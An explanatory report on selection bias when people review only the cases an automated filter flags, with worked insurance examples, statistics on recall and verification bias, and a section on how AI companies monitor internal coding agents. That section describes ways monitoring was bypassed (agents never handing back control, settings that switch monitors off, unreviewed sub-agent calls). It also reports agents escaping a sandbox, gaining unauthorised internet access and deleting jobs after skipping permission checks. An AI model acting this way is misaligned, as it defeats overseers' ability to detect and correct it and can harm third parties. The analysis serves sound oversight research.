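# Selection bias in review by exception: when people see only the AI outputs a filter flags

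## How review by exception works

In review by exception, people check only the cases that an automated filter flags. The filter may be a single rule (such as flagging any payment above a set sum), a statistical classifier, or an AI model that scans another AI model's output. Unflagged cases go through without a person looking at them. Banks check transactions for money laundering this way, and cloud companies use it to catch abuse of the AI models they host.

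Review by exception creates a selection bias because the cases people examine differ systematically from the cases they don't. The organisation learns about its errors from flagged cases, which are the ones the filter could recognise. If the filter misses a kind of error, the organisation's records miss it too, so they show fewer errors than actually occurred.

### From the manager's desk to the alert queue

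Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer known for "scientific management", set out the idea of review by exception long before computers, in a 1903 paper to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers that later became the book *Shop Management* (Taylor, 1911). He described the manager of a large business as "fairly swamped" by letters and reports, initialing each one in the belief that this kept him in touch. Under Taylor's exception principle, the manager gets only condensed reports comparing results with past averages or standards, and an assistant first goes over these and points out the departures. The manager can then see in a few minutes how the business is doing, and Taylor wanted him to spend the time saved on broad policy and on judging the important men under him.

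Taylor's version had safeguards that a modern filter often lacks. His reports covered every element of the management, so a person read a summary of everything, even if the manager did not. The assistant had to mark both the especially good exceptions and the bad ones, whereas a filter built to catch errors isn't designed to flag a result that looks unusually good. Elsewhere in *Shop Management*, Taylor insisted that inspection be running smoothly before anyone pushed the men to produce more, because otherwise quality would probably fall as quantity rose.

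Computers then took over the assistant's job. By the 1960s they were printing far more than anyone could read. In *Management Misinformation Systems*, Ackoff (1967) mentioned a daily stock report of about six hundred pages that circulated among managers. He argued that managers suffered more from too much irrelevant information than from too little relevant information. If so, he wrote, an information system's most important functions are filtering and condensing information.

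Simpson (1971), in *Management by Exception*, describes review by exception in a US Army office that looked after the M60 tank. Staff took 25 spare parts that one command managed, looked for each part's computer record, and ran the parts through a chart of yes-or-no questions. The chart flagged eight parts, four because they had no record and four because their records showed less stock on hand than the safety level. The other seventeen passed, and the office turned its attention to the eight. One of the eight had enough stock, but the figure in the computer was wrong. Simpson's article describes no check for the opposite error among the seventeen, where the computer showed enough stock but the shelf was empty.

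Banks apply the same method to transactions. The FFIEC, a council of US financial regulators, describes filters of increasing complexity in its manual for bank examiners, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* (BSA stands for the Bank Secrecy Act). The simplest is a report of all cash activity above $10,000. A more complex one picks up repeated smaller sums, such as deposits of $3,000 that add up to $30,000 over 15 days. Larger banks typically use automated surveillance that applies many rules at once or compares each account with its own history and with similar accounts.

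AI monitors are the newest filters used in review by exception. Microsoft hosts models from OpenAI and others on a service where classifier models score customers' prompts and the models' outputs for harmful content, and other algorithms search for patterns of abuse. Authorised employees may then assess what these systems flag. AI developers monitor their own agents in a similar way. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes one such system, which sends suspicious sessions to people.

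### Why organisations use it

Teams review by exception mainly because attention is scarce. Herbert Simon wrote in a 1971 essay that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, 2015). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that when a fixed number of reviewers cover every case, each case gets less scrutiny, so reviewing everything may not catch more problems. If a team with time to read 20,000 cases carefully each month tried to read a million, it would have a fiftieth of the time for each.

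Speed is another reason to review by exception, especially when an AI system produces the outputs. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If a person had to approve every output, the wait would grow.

Privacy rules can also limit what reviewers may see, even when they have time to see more. Microsoft lets the employees who assess possible abuse open a customer's prompts and outputs only if the monitoring system has already flagged them or they belong to a suspicious pattern of use, and a team manager must approve the access. This protects customers' privacy, but it prevents reviewers from sampling unflagged prompts at random to find out what the classifiers missed.

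These are good reasons, and a decent filter does send scarce reviewers to the outputs where errors are most common. But using the flags to count the organisation's errors as well causes problems.

### The pipeline

Suppose an insurer lets an AI system settle claims. The system decides each claim, and a filter then scans the decision and the documents in the file. The filter flags the claim if a rule applies or if a score passes a threshold that someone at the insurer chose. Lowering the threshold sends more claims to people, which usually catches more errors and raises more false alarms.

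Flagged claims go into a queue. When reviewers can't get through the whole queue, its order determines which claims they read. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of AI checks on SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, reviewers work through flags in a fixed order until staff time runs out, so flags near the bottom may go unread. Pistillo and colleagues note that people at AI companies also read only a subset of what the monitors flag.

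Finally, a reviewer reads the claim and decides. At Microsoft, the reviewer follows written guidelines to confirm or correct the filter's classification. In a bank, an investigator researches the alert and passes the findings to a person or committee that makes the final decision. Reviewers also make mistakes. The SNAP simulation assumes that human review leads to the correction of only 80% of the real errors it covers.

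Each step after the flag leaves a record. The FFIEC manual says banks should document the reason for each decision to report or not report a transaction to the authorities. It also suggests that examiners learn how a bank's process works and then follow an alert through all of it. This is a sensible way to check whether the bank handles its alerts properly, but examiners can't use it on a transaction that raised no alert, because there are no investigator's notes or recorded decision to follow.

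### What the filter has to get right

Review by exception depends on the filter's builder knowing what an error looks like and being able to describe it in terms the filter can detect. Lewis (1976), in *Change Identification*, complained that managers praised the exception principle while very little in the literature said what an exception was, and that nobody could manage by exception without a definition. He defined an exception as "a significant change with an identifiable cause". That definition suits a sales figure or a stock level, but it would not help with an AI system that has made the same mistake since its first day, because nothing changes.

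A filter can also follow a clear definition and still miss the behaviour it was meant to catch. The FFIEC manual gives the example of a bank whose filter for "structuring" (splitting up cash deposits to avoid official reports) responds only to daily cash transactions above $10,000. People who structure deposits commonly keep each one slightly under that sum, so the filter misses those deposits.

A filter cannot detect an error that leaves no trace in its input. In the SNAP simulation, the AI system screens every case, but its input is the case documents. If an applicant never mentioned a job, those documents are unlikely to contain any sign of the income, so *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* assumes that such errors stay unflagged and uncorrected. Lowering the threshold would not help, because there is not even a weak signal to detect.

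The filter may also be built on the same mistaken definition of normal as the system it monitors. Ackoff described a company division with a computerised stock system that ordered parts automatically and produced many reports on the stock and on its own actions. He asked for a list of about thirty parts that had been overstocked when the system was installed, and began plotting their stock levels from old daily reports. The program was reordering the first part whenever stock reached the maximum allowable level, when it should have waited for the much lower reorder point. The designer thought Ackoff had found one of the system's few errors by luck, but more than half the parts on the list had the same fault. By a rough calculation that day, the system was costing almost $150,000 a month more than the old manual one.

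Ackoff had picked parts with a history of overstocking, so "more than half" can't be applied to the whole warehouse. The figures that revealed the fault had been in the daily reports all along, but for about a year no one had read them with the question in mind. Ackoff thought this was partly because the managers felt incompetent to ask.

### Precision, recall and the empty row

The following figures for the insurer are invented. The AI system handles 1,000,000 claims a month. The filter flags 20,000 of them, and people read all 20,000 and find 5,000 that the system got wrong. In this example the readers are always right, which is a generous assumption. The other 980,000 claims pass unread.

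Any such review fits a two-by-two table, with the filter's verdict down the side and the truth along the top. This is the table as the insurer can fill it in:

| | Wrong | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | a = 5,000 | b = 15,000 | 20,000 |
| Unflagged | c = ? | d = ? | 980,000 |
| All claims | ? | ? | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real errors, a ÷ (a + b). Here it is 5,000 out of 20,000, or 25%, so three in four flags are false alarms. The insurer can calculate this because people have read every claim in the top row.

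Recall is the share of all real errors that the filter flags, a ÷ (a + c). The unflagged error rate is the share of unflagged cases that are real errors, c ÷ (c + d). Statisticians call it the false omission rate, and lawyers who search large document collections call it the elusion rate. Calculating either figure requires c, which is unknown until a person reads unflagged claims. The insurer knows that c and d add up to 980,000, but it can't work out either number from the top row.

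Researchers can report recall when they have another way of knowing where the errors are. In *Exception Reporting Information System for Ill-Structured Decision Problems*, Montazemi, Conrath and Higgins tested a reporting system with ten managers who had to evaluate their subordinates. They found that the system detected over 97% of the exceptions and never marked expected performance as needing attention. The result is excellent, but the trial was very small. The percentage is meaningful only because the test had a count of all the exceptions, including the few that the system missed.

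The insurer has no such count. Suppose 9,800 of the 980,000 unread claims are also wrong. Then c is 9,800, d is 970,200, and the system made 14,800 errors in the month.

| Figure | Formula | What the insurer has | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | a ÷ (a + b) | 25% | 25% |
| Recall | a ÷ (a + c) | no figure | 34% |
| Unflagged error rate | c ÷ (c + d) | no figure | 1% |
| Error rate, all claims | (a + c) ÷ 1,000,000 | 0.5% on the dashboard | 1.48% |

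The dashboard's 0.5% is the 5,000 known errors divided by the million claims. Both numbers are correct, but dividing them gives the error rate only if c is zero, meaning that all 980,000 claims no one has read are correct. The true rate is about three times as high.

This filter is fairly good. A flagged claim is 25 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, so reviewers with time for only 20,000 claims find far more errors by reading the flagged ones than by reading 20,000 drawn at random, which would contain about 300 errors. Yet two thirds of the errors are among the unflagged claims, which nobody reads. There are 49 times as many unflagged claims as flagged ones, so even an error rate of about 1% among them produces more errors than the reviewers found.

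## Counting what people see when a filter chooses the cases

The insurer could truthfully tell a regulator that it monitors 100% of its claims and that people review 100% of the alerts. The first figure is a share of all claims, and the second is a share of the 20,000 claims that the filter flagged. People read one claim in fifty, but a regulator who heard only the two percentages might suppose that they read most of the claims.

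It takes four numbers to work out what such a statement covers:

| Number | Insurer's calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scan coverage: the share of all work that the filter examines | 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 | 100% |
| Flag review rate: the share of flags that a person reads | 20,000 ÷ 20,000 | 100% |
| Human coverage: the share of all work that a person reads | 20,000 ÷ 1,000,000 | 2% |
| Random audit rate: the share of unflagged work that a person reads after a random draw | 0 ÷ 980,000 | 0% |

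When people read only flagged cases, human coverage equals scan coverage times the flag rate (the share of scanned work that the filter flags) times the flag review rate. For the insurer, that is 100% × 2% × 100% = 2%. If the insurer publishes only its scan coverage and flag review rate, readers see two figures of 100% but not the 2% flag rate that makes human coverage low.

When the filter's threshold changes, the two published figures also don't reflect how many claims people read. If the insurer raises the threshold until the filter flags only 1,000 claims a month, scan coverage and the flag review rate both stay at 100%, while human coverage drops to 0.1%. If it lowers the threshold until the filter flags 40,000, and the staff still have time for 20,000, the flag review rate falls to 50%, although people are reading as many claims as before. A manager whose boss watches the flag review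 rate therefore has a reason to keep the threshold high.

The random audit rate needs its own row because it barely affects human coverage. If the reviewers also read 2,000 unflagged claims drawn at random, human coverage would rise only from 2% to 2.2%, but the insurer would have its first evidence about the other 980,000 claims. At an unflagged error rate of 1%, the sample would contain about 20 wrong ones. "Unflagged" here includes any work the filter never scanned, since no person looked at that either.

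### OpenAI's 99.9%

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that an AI monitor scanned 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. The monitor receives the whole conversation, including the agent's written reasoning and the commands it ran. Out of tens of millions of conversations, about 1,000 of moderate severity went to people. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, put the share that OpenAI escalated for review at between 0.001% and 0.01%. This range fits the counts, since 1,000 conversations are 0.01% of 10 million and 0.001% of 100 million.

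So the scan covered almost every conversation, while dedicated safety reviewers reviewed at most about one in 10,000. Employees who give an agent a task will often look at the result too, and some OpenAI employees reported misbehaviour they had noticed themselves. The share of agent work that someone has glanced at is presumably much higher than 0.01%, but nobody has published the figure, and glancing at finished code is a poor way to find out what the agent did along the way.

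OpenAI put the unscanned share at under 0.1%, mostly from bespoke or local set-ups. In tens of millions of conversations, 0.1% would be between 10,000 and 100,000, at least ten times as many as were sent to people. Conversations from unusual set-ups may well go wrong in unusual ways, so the error rate in the other 99.9% may not be a reliable estimate of theirs.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later found a bigger gap when they examined OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), a Spanish-language comparison of the companies' disclosures, they found that about 10% of the traffic due for monitoring from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may have gone unreviewed between May and July. They also found that an agent could put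 off monitoring indefinitely by never handing control back to the user, and that two settings in requests to the model switched monitoring off. OpenAI says it has fixed most of these faults.

The 10% concerns later months, so it doesn't refute the March figure, but it does show how a company can get its own scan coverage wrong. If OpenAI counted only the conversations that reached its monitoring system, it would miss the rest. A sound figure needs an independent count of all traffic as its denominator, for example from server or billing logs.

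OpenAI has since widened its scanning. By October 2026 it was monitoring all evaluations and reinforcement-learning runs (training by trial and reward) of its most advanced models, as well as internal Codex use, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But outside that advanced training, Diario TI reports, alerts go to human responders only in working hours, and OpenAI has switched them off altogether for internal Codex traffic. People can still read the Codex flags later, but nobody is on call to respond to them, as someone is for the advanced training runs.

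### Anthropic's fifty transcripts a week

Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of internal AI use a week, and people read about 50 of them, so the flag review rate is 0.05%. Before people read any, an automated step filters out apparent false alarms and AI models summarise what remains. A flag at the insurer means that a person will read the claim, whereas a flag at Anthropic usually leads only to automated processing.

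Anthropic does not report the total number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues estimate it from the flag rate. Anthropic says that the monitors flag one to two transcripts in every thousand, so 100,000 flags would mean 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Fifty human reviews then cover between 0.00005% and 0.0001% of all transcripts, and at that rate the insurer's staff would read at most one claim a month.

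The estimate takes the number of human reviews from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report and the flag rate from a later article, so it assumes that both describe the same monitors at about the same time. It also assumes that each of the 50 "trajectories" people read (an agent's sequence of steps on a task) counts as one transcript. It applies only to Anthropic's most-used internal platform and, like the OpenAI figure, ignores employees who look at their own agents' work. These limitations do little to weaken the conclusion, because even if the estimate were 100 times too low, people would still read only one transcript in 10,000.

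Anthropic's scan coverage is harder to state because it depends on the type of traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, lists the rates that Anthropic disclosed. In the table, a scaffold is the software that lets a model act as an agent, a completion is the model's output, and a tool call is a step in which the model runs a command or uses another program.

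| Internal traffic | What the monitor scans | Share scanned |
|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended reasoning, from common agent scaffolds | Completion only | All |
| Completions with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Completion only | 5% |
| Tool calls with real impact, from common coding scaffolds | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
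| Everything else | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A single percentage for the whole company would depend heavily on the unit counted. About half of the tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) from agent scaffolds pass through the prompt-and-completion monitor at some point, yet most of the rates in the table are far below half.

A 0.2% sample differs from the random audit in the last row of the insurer's table because a monitor scans the sample and people see only what it flags. Anthropic can use the sample to estimate how much the monitor would flag if it scanned all the traffic of that type. Ten flags in the sample, for example, would give an estimate of about 5,000. But Anthropic can't use the sample, or even a full scan, to find out how many errors the monitor fails to recognise, because no person reads the transcripts that it passes.

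Low sampling rates also let isolated events through. If each item independently has a 0.2% chance of being scanned, an agent would have to repeat a bad action about 350 times before even a perfect monitor had a 50% chance of catching it at least once. Diario TI reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, and the traffic from those tests was sampled at this rate. The earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The blogger Zvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in the evaluation before that review uncovered it.

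Anthropic has also expanded its monitoring after the fact, which now covers "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage", according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026. That probably closes part of the gap, but "most" isn't precise enough to use in a calculation.

### Work that no filter scanned

A filter can also be switched off without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, the contractors who supply Anthropic with human feedback used its models without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological content. Roughly 50,000 people, vetted only by the contracting firms, had about 133 million exchanges with the models, according to ai.rud.is. The software setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging of flags, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon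 filters off*, so none of this traffic could reach a reviewer through the normal route.

The contractor traffic produced no flags during those eleven months, so a report that people had read every recorded flag would have been true. The flag review rate therefore could not reveal the problem. Someone tracking scan coverage for each traffic source might have noticed it, because coverage of the contractor traffic would have been zero.

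Anthropic later ran a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every human message from the period. The Next Web reports that it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams on the same system. Only 62 of the flagged transcripts did not come from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful output from a model, as a test), and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. This is somewhat reassuring, but Sonnet 5 was also a filter, so the 1,197 transcripts exclude any high-risk ones it failed to recognise.

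ai.rud.is also describes a smaller case from the same risk report. An Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out from the deletion itself. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

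METR had found related weaknesses at Anthropic in March. One of its researchers spent three weeks trying to get past part of the monitoring there. Diario TI reports that he found that changing one setting greatly reduced the chance that monitors would scan a piece of traffic, and that a bug left calls to sub-agents unreviewed. Anthropic fixed the bug within 24 hours. Someone has to keep testing scan coverage, because ordinary software changes can quickly lower it.

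### The companies' case for scanning everything

Full scanning is still worth doing. OpenAI's monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, plus others that no employee had. Employees weren't searching systematically, so their reports were easy to improve on, but the extra cases were real and OpenAI would have missed them without the monitor.

As at the insurer, reading at random could not replace the filter, and its disadvantage grows as errors become rarer. Suppose one transcript in 100,000 contained a serious incident, and people read 50 random transcripts out of 50 million each week. There would be 500 incidents a week, and the readers would find one about every 38 years. A monitor that caught even a tenth of the incidents would flag 50 a week.

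The monitors can also raise an alarm quickly. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation escaped their sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain them) and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring after the attack and knew what the attack looked like, so the replay is weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks. But the monitoring also caught a live breach in September, when a model in training got onto the internet through a configuration fault. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later.

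I think these results justify scanning as much traffic as possible.

 They don't tell anyone how many incidents the monitors miss, and that is the question outside researchers have pressed.

### What outside researchers ask companies to publish

In *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) argues that outsiders can't judge how well this monitoring works from what OpenAI and Anthropic have made public. Anthropic tests its monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misbehaving AI might do. GovAI criticises Anthropic for reporting how often the monitors flag these transcripts but not how often the transcripts get past the later filters and reach a human reviewer. Only one flag in 2,000 reaches a person, so those later filters could matter more than the monitor does. GovAI also argues that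 OpenAI's comparison with employee reports shows little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

GovAI asks companies to publish the fraction of model outputs they monitor, broken down by type of deployment. It also asks for the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the fraction of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. It asks companies to make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, because otherwise the detection figures mean little.

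Pistillo and colleagues want a government-backed reporting standard and propose two measures of review for it. One is the share of seeded errors that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. They single out the human step because no company has published a test of it. Anthropic acknowledges not extensively evaluating its summarisation and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

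Their other measure is the time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to a review, and from the review to a fix. In OpenAI's September case, the first two stages took under 20 minutes, but the training run continued for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. The measure would also show when a queue is overloaded. If an incident at Anthropic produced 5,000 flags that all needed human review, reviewers clearing 50 a week would need almost two years. Pistillo and colleagues accept that staff could work faster in an emergency, but doubt that this would be enough in a severe one. They also want companies to report separately the flags that AI resolves without a person.

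Google DeepMind's June 2026 roadmap similarly proposes measuring coverage, detection and response time, according to Diario TI. The company says a prototype monitor has reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks, but outsiders can't calculate scan coverage without the total number of tasks.

Published figures also need checking, as the Codex gap showed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would examine whether monitors cover the agent activity that matters and reliably flag harm, and whether people handle the flags properly. They would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could redact sensitive information, but not findings that merely made it look bad. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to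 hosting such evaluators.

Neither GovAI's list nor Apollo's includes the random audit rate. Both rely on planted attacks to measure what the monitors miss, which can only test for kinds of failure that someone has already thought of. A company could publish everything on both lists without anyone ever reading a randomly chosen unflagged transcript.

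## What flagged cases can and cannot show

The insurer's 20,000 flagged claims are enough to work out the filter's precision, but not its recall, however carefully people read them.

### Two months with the same dashboard

Suppose the filter misses 200 wrong claims in one month and 9,800 in another.

| | Month A | Month B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims, all read | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Errors found among them | 5,000 | 5,000 |
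| Precision | 25% | 25% |
| Error rate on the dashboard | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Errors among the 980,000 unflagged claims | 200 | 9,800 |
| Recall | 96% | 34% |
| True error rate | 0.52% | 1.48% |

The insurer sees only the first four rows, which are identical.

Precision depends only on a and b, which the reviewers know. Recall also depends on c, the number of unflagged errors, which could be any whole number from 0 to 980,000 without changing any flag or any reviewer's finding. A formula that uses only the flagged claims would give the same answer in all of those cases, but the true recall is different in each, so no such formula can be right in general. The unflagged error rate and the overall error rate also depend on c, so they can't be calculated from the flagged claims alone either.

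Even precision can be measured reliably only if people read every flag or a fair sample of them. As de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a medical test's predictive value (the medical term for precision) is unbiased if the test result alone decides which patients get checked, but it can be wrong if other information about the patient also affects that decision. If the insurer's staff read only the 8,000 flags that worried them most and found 4,000 errors, they would measure a precision of 50%, twice the true figure.

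### The widest range the truth could take

The economist Charles Manski worked out how much one can still learn when some outcomes are missing and nobody knows why. Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, splits the overall rate into a part that researchers observe and a part that they don't. For the insurer:

Error rate = (share read × error rate among read claims) + (share unread × error rate among unread claims)

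Error rate = (2% × 25%) + (98% × u)

The error rate among unflagged outputs, u, could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the true error rate is between 0.5% and 98.5%. Recall is 0.5% ÷ (0.5% + 98% × u), so it is between 0.5% and 100%.

Manski applied the method to a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers met 106 men in December 1985. Six months later they could find only 64 of them, and 21 of those had a home. If none of the 42 missing men had found a home, the share for the whole group was 21 out of 106, or 20%. If all of them had, it was 63 out of 106, or 59%. The range is useful because researchers knew what had happened to most of the men.

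For a yes-or-no outcome, the width of the range equals the share of cases that nobody observed. That share was about 40% for the homeless men and is 98% for the insurer's claims. Collecting more months of flagged claims wouldn't narrow the insurer's range, because 98% of each new month's claims would also go unread. Doubling the number of claims people read would narrow it only from 98 percentage points to 96.

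The flags don't rule out the possibility that 98.5% of the claims are wrong. A sensible manager wouldn't believe that, but must be relying on some other knowledge or assumption to reject it.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

If we make the mild assumption that the filter does better than chance, unflagged claims are wrong no more often than flagged ones, so the unflagged error rate is at most 25%.

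If the filter gives each claim a score, the insurer can also estimate an upper limit on the error rate among unflagged claims. Suppose the lower-scoring half of the flagged claims, 10,000 in all, contained 1,000 of the errors, a rate of 10%. If claims below the threshold are wrong no more often than these, the unflagged error rate is at most 10%.

| Assumption about unflagged claims | True error rate | Recall |
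|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% to 98.5% | 0.5% to 100% |
| Wrong no more often than flagged claims | 0.5% to 25% | 2% to 100% |
| Wrong no more often than the lower-scoring flags | 0.5% to 10.3% | 4.9% to 100% |
| Never wrong | 0.5% | 100% |

The dashboard's 0.5% depends on the assumption in the last row. That assumption is the least plausible of those listed, and the only one that gives a single answer.

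The flagged claims offer a partial test of the third assumption. If those with lower scores turned out to be wrong as often as those with higher scores, the insurer would have good reason to doubt that scores below the threshold mean much. But a clear fall in the error rate as scores drop among flagged claims wouldn't prove that the trend continues below the threshold. The filter may give low scores to a common kind of error that it can't detect, such as income that an applicant never mentioned. To find out, the insurer needs people to read unflagged claims.

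### Verification bias in medicine

Doctors ran into this problem decades ago. Patients who test positive usually go on to a more definitive examination, such as a biopsy in prostate screening, and most who test negative don't. Researchers who calculate a test's accuracy from the examined patients alone get the wrong answer. This error is called verification bias.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It takes the error rate among the checked cases in each group and applies it to the whole group. In this report's terms:

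Corrected recall = (p₁ × n₁) ÷ (p₁ × n₁ + p₂ × n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged cases, and p₁ and p₂ are the error rates among the checked cases in each group.

In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an invented example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and biopsies of 75 of those find 50 cancers. The other 400 have normal scans, and biopsies of 40 of those find 5 cancers. Among the patients with a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. The correction applies the cancer rate among biopsied patients to everyone with the same scan result. This gives about 67 cancers among all the abnormal scans and 50 among all the normal ones, for an estimated recall of about 57%.

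The correction needs some checked negatives, and the insurer has none. Its p₂ would be zero errors divided by zero checks, which is undefined. An analyst who skipped the correction and calculated recall from the reviewed claims alone would get 5,000 out of 5,000, or 100%, as they would for any other filter reviewed this way.

A few checked negatives aren't enough either. If the biopsies in the example had found two cancers among the 40 normal scans, corrected recall would be 77%. One cancer would make it 87%, and none would make it 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100% because it had no missed cases. They calculated that one missed case would have cut it to 70%. In a heart study with 32 missed cases, corrected recall was 65%, and it would have changed only to 68% with 25 missed cases or 62% with 40. The stability of the estimate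 therefore depends more on how many misses people find than on how many cases they check. This is a problem for a good filter because its misses are rare.

### When checks depend on unrecorded information

The Begg-Greenes correction also assumes that, among cases with the same filter result, the ones people check resemble the ones they don't. A more general version allows checking to depend on other recorded facts. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of breast cancer diagnosis, uses imaging and clinical information this way. An insurer could similarly apply the formula to each type of claim separately and add up the results.

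The correction can't account for information nobody recorded. Suppose staff also read 1,000 unflagged claims after customers phoned to complain, but kept no record of the calls. They find 200 errors, so p₂ is 20%. The correction applies that rate to all 980,000 unflagged claims, giving 196,000 errors and a recall of 2.5%, far below the true recall of 34% in month B.

The mistake can also make the filter look better than it is. If staff prefer short, simple files and find one error in 1,000, the projection gives only 980 missed errors and a recall of 84%. Auditors have rules against projecting from hand-picked items for much the same reason.

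Someone who has only the checked cases can't tell which of these mistakes has occurred. De Groot and colleagues point out that one can't test from the data at hand whether unrecorded information influenced the checks. They suggest calculating how much the answer would change if it had, which is sensible but doesn't show which of the resulting answers is right.

### Selective labels in machine learning

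Machine-learning researchers found the problem again when they tried to compare algorithms with human decision-makers. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. Researchers can find out whether a defendant would return to court only if the judge releases them. The true answer, or label, therefore exists only for people whom an earlier decision selected. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied the same problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (working paper 2017, journal version 2018).

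Judges may also act on information missing from the data, such as how a defendant behaves in court. Both groups of researchers dealt with this by using cases on which judges disagree. A single filter with a fixed threshold treats identical cases identically, so it creates no such disagreement.

That consistency is a problem even when there is no hidden information. Standard corrections give extra weight to labelled cases that resemble unlabelled ones, so they need every kind of case to have some chance of being labelled. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that this condition often fails. In New Hampshire, for instance, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, so there may be no released murder suspects to learn from. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024)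 adds that sharp thresholds for testing patients make such gaps likely. A filter that alone decides what people read creates the same kind of gap, because claims below its threshold have no chance of being labelled.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating experts' judgement as correct wherever the experts almost always agree. This is reasonable if they agree because they know what they are doing. Doing the same with a filter would be a bad idea, because its verdicts can be consistent even when they are wrong. Accepting its verdict on unflagged claims would reproduce the dashboard's 0.5%.

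Hidden information can reverse a result as well as weaken it. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among patients who had an invasive heart examination, the models predicted who would need a blocked artery treated with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77. Among patients who had no such test, the models' AUCs for serious heart trouble within 30 days were 0.38 to 0.48, meaning that they tended to give safer patients higher scores.

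This happens because doctors usually order the examination for a patient with a normal-looking ECG only if something else worries them, such as severe symptoms. Among examined patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease, and a model given only the ECG learns this false pattern.

The outcome measured was different in the two groups, which could account for some of the drop. But Schubert and colleagues also took models trained at another hospital and tested them on the same unexamined patients and 30-day outcome. A model trained to detect heart attacks from a blocked artery, which tend to show on an ECG, scored 0.71. One trained to detect unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.31. The change of outcome can't explain that gap, because both models were tested on the same one.

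They also tested a weighting correction in a simulation where they knew the true outcomes. The AUC among untested patients was 0.378 without the correction, and weighting by the information available to the model did not change it. Including the hidden signal that had prompted the tests, which real organisations seldom have on file, raised it to 0.638.

In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) use Manski's approach to study how accurate and how fair an algorithm can be when some labels are missing. To get a single answer, they must assume that recorded facts fully explain which labels are missing and that every kind of case has a real chance of a label. The second assumption fails when people review only flagged cases, because unflagged cases have no chance of a label.

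### A classifier that chose its own test cases

People often judge a classifier by its ROC curve, which plots recall against specificity (the share of correct cases that the classifier passes) at every threshold. The AUC is the area under this curve. *ROC curves and nonrandom data* (Cook, 2016) shows what happens to the curve when the classifier chose the test cases.

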